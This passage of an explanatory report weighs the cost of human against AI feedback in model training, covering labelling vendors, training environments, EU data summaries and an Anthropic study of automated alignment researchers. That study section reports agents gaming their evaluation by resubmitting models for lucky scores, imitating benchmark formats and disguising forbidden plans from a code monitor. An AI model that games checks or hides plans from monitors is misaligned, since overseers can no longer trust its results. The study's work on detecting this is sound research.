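A fairer comparison would set a full year of computing against a full year of labelling. If the final runs cost $1 and labelling cost $3.10, $2.10 of other research computing would make the totals equal. Epoch AI found that even the smaller developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing for experiments than for final runs, so computing probably costs more than labelling over a full year. Vendors' revenue understates the cost of labelling because it leaves out labellers whom laboratories employ directly, but those labellers would have to be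 very expensive to restore a three-to-one ratio.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and say that Mercor largely drove this figure. The figure can't be the growth of the whole industry, because if vendors took in $2 billion in 2024, they would have taken in only $23 million the year before. Mercor was also too small to raise the industry total that much, since Sacra puts its annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024. The 88 may be an average of separate companies' growth rates, which would give a tiny company as much weight as Scale AI.

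The two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per human example. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning, using about 140,000 examples. At $100 each, the examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But MiniMax didn't disclose what it paid for the examples, and at any price below about $3.57 each, they would have cost less than the computing.

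The other model, SkyRL-SQL, turns questions into database queries. Its training used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000. This model illustrates their point better, because the data would cost more than the computing at any price above 60 cents per example. Good human examples can make up most of the cost of a small, specialised training run even if they are a modest part of a large laboratory's budget.

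### Fewer generalists, more specialists

Some laboratories and their contractors have cut ordinary labelling work. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 people from the team that trained its chatbot, Grok. xAI said it was moving away from generalists and would increase its team of specialists tenfold. The same month, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied people to rate Google's AI answers, had dismissed more than 200 of them.

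The xAI cuts fit the buying rule. An AI judge can replace a generalist who picks the clearer of two emails, but it can't easily replace an accountant who knows which expenses a company may deduct. The GlobalLogic dismissals are harder to interpret because they came during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Neither case shows how many of the workers AI judges replaced.

Specialists increasingly build the tasks and tests that models learn from, including training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. One example is a copy of an accounting program with a set of invoices and an automatic check of the final accounts. Mercor said it would use its new funding to help train and test agents on professional tasks like this.

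An environment lets a laboratory reuse a few hours of expert work across many attempts. If it costs $5,000 to have an accountant and an engineer build one, and the model attempts its tasks 100,000 times, the human work costs 5 cents per attempt. Paying an expert to judge every attempt would cost far more. The laboratory buys fewer human judgements, but it may spend more on people because it wants hundreds of environments.

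Vendors now use a lot of AI themselves. Mercor's chief executive says the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Those salaries cover Mercor's own staff, whom Outlook Business put at about 400, and not its contractors. If the staff earned $200,000 each on average, Mercor would spend $80 million a year on salaries and $240 million on AI, both far less than the roughly $1.5 billion a year that its contractors earn.

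Mercor may use the AI to interview applicants, check finished work or help write the tasks, but it doesn't give a breakdown. If AI helps write or judge the data, part of what a laboratory records as spending on human feedback pays for AI.

### What the laboratories disclose

Developers who sell general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that OpenAI uses every major source of data covered here. OpenAI used users' conversations and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models made by OpenAI and others. Its vendors and "experienced professionals" created other data, including examples of office work.

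Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data used in reinforcement learning. Besides customers' chats, Anthropic may use data from employees who try internal versions of its models. It also trained on synthetic data, some of it from models it doesn't sell.

That summary doesn't mention hired labellers, but Anthropic's longer *System Card* (2026) on the same model's training and safety tests does. Anthropic says there that it hires workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

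Neither company discloses how many judgements came from people and how many from AI, or what it spent on each. The EU form reveals little about this because it asks for the total amount of text only in broad ranges. Both companies ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens, or 0.01% of 10 trillion, so a laboratory could replace all its human comparisons with AI ones without changing its answer.

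### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also take over decisions about which training data to create. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study that tested this on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and made-up claims. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on small open-weight models, one fault at a time.

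For each fault, the study went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed earlier research, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.
2. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote it up. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or using test data.
3. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
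4. A separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks for the fault and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

The score for each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. If a model improved from 40% to 70%, it closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps would score 17% rather than 34%.

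The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models nearly always did better than the originals in conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The test favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

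An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the survey or the graphics processors, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

People still chose the faults and the benchmarks, and when they gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the agents' methods didn't generalise. Cheap AI research may therefore raise the value of people who can design good tests, much as cheap AI verdicts can raise the value of people who write rubrics.

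Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's score in the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

This doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can replace a laboratory's usual feedback. The early version had already learned from some data on safe behaviour, and the audit covered only the ten faults. The agent also used the Petri audit to choose its best result, so its 65% partly measures how well it had adapted to that test. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody checked whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

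The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported method. In 26 of the flagged attempts, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor could only count the cheating it recognised.

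Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than the one behind the agents, says the model is still far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. Finding a good fix for a fault that already has several tests is only one part of their job, and it is unusually easy to score.

### What laboratories would need to publish

Outsiders could learn whether AI feedback is replacing people if laboratories published a few figures each year:

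| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of feedback spending that goes to people, AI judges and training environments | Whether people's share falls as AI judgements get cheaper |
| Number of human judgements, with generalists and specialists listed separately | Whether higher spending buys more judgements or only more expensive ones |
| Hours people spend on rubrics, tasks and checks | Whether people have moved from judging answers to supporting AI judges |
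| Share of vendors' work that AI wrote or judged | How much "human" data really comes from people |
| Errors that independent experts find in samples of human and AI labels | Which source causes more of the harm that ordinary tests miss |

Even with all of these, a fall in people's share wouldn't prove that cheap AI feedback caused it, since a laboratory might also have changed its products or training methods. A laboratory could test the cause directly by giving two teams the same model and budget but charging them different internal prices for AI judgements. If the team with the cheaper AI judge hired more experts than the other team, AI judgements and experts would be complements.

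Anthropic may soon have to reveal more about its finances. Its *Announcements* page lists a filing for a proposed public share offering, which the company began presenting to investors on 10 November 2026. Such filings normally include total spending on research and development, but companies rarely have to separate labellers' pay from the cost of running AI judges. Publishing the percentage spent on each would answer most of the question without revealing the size of the budget.
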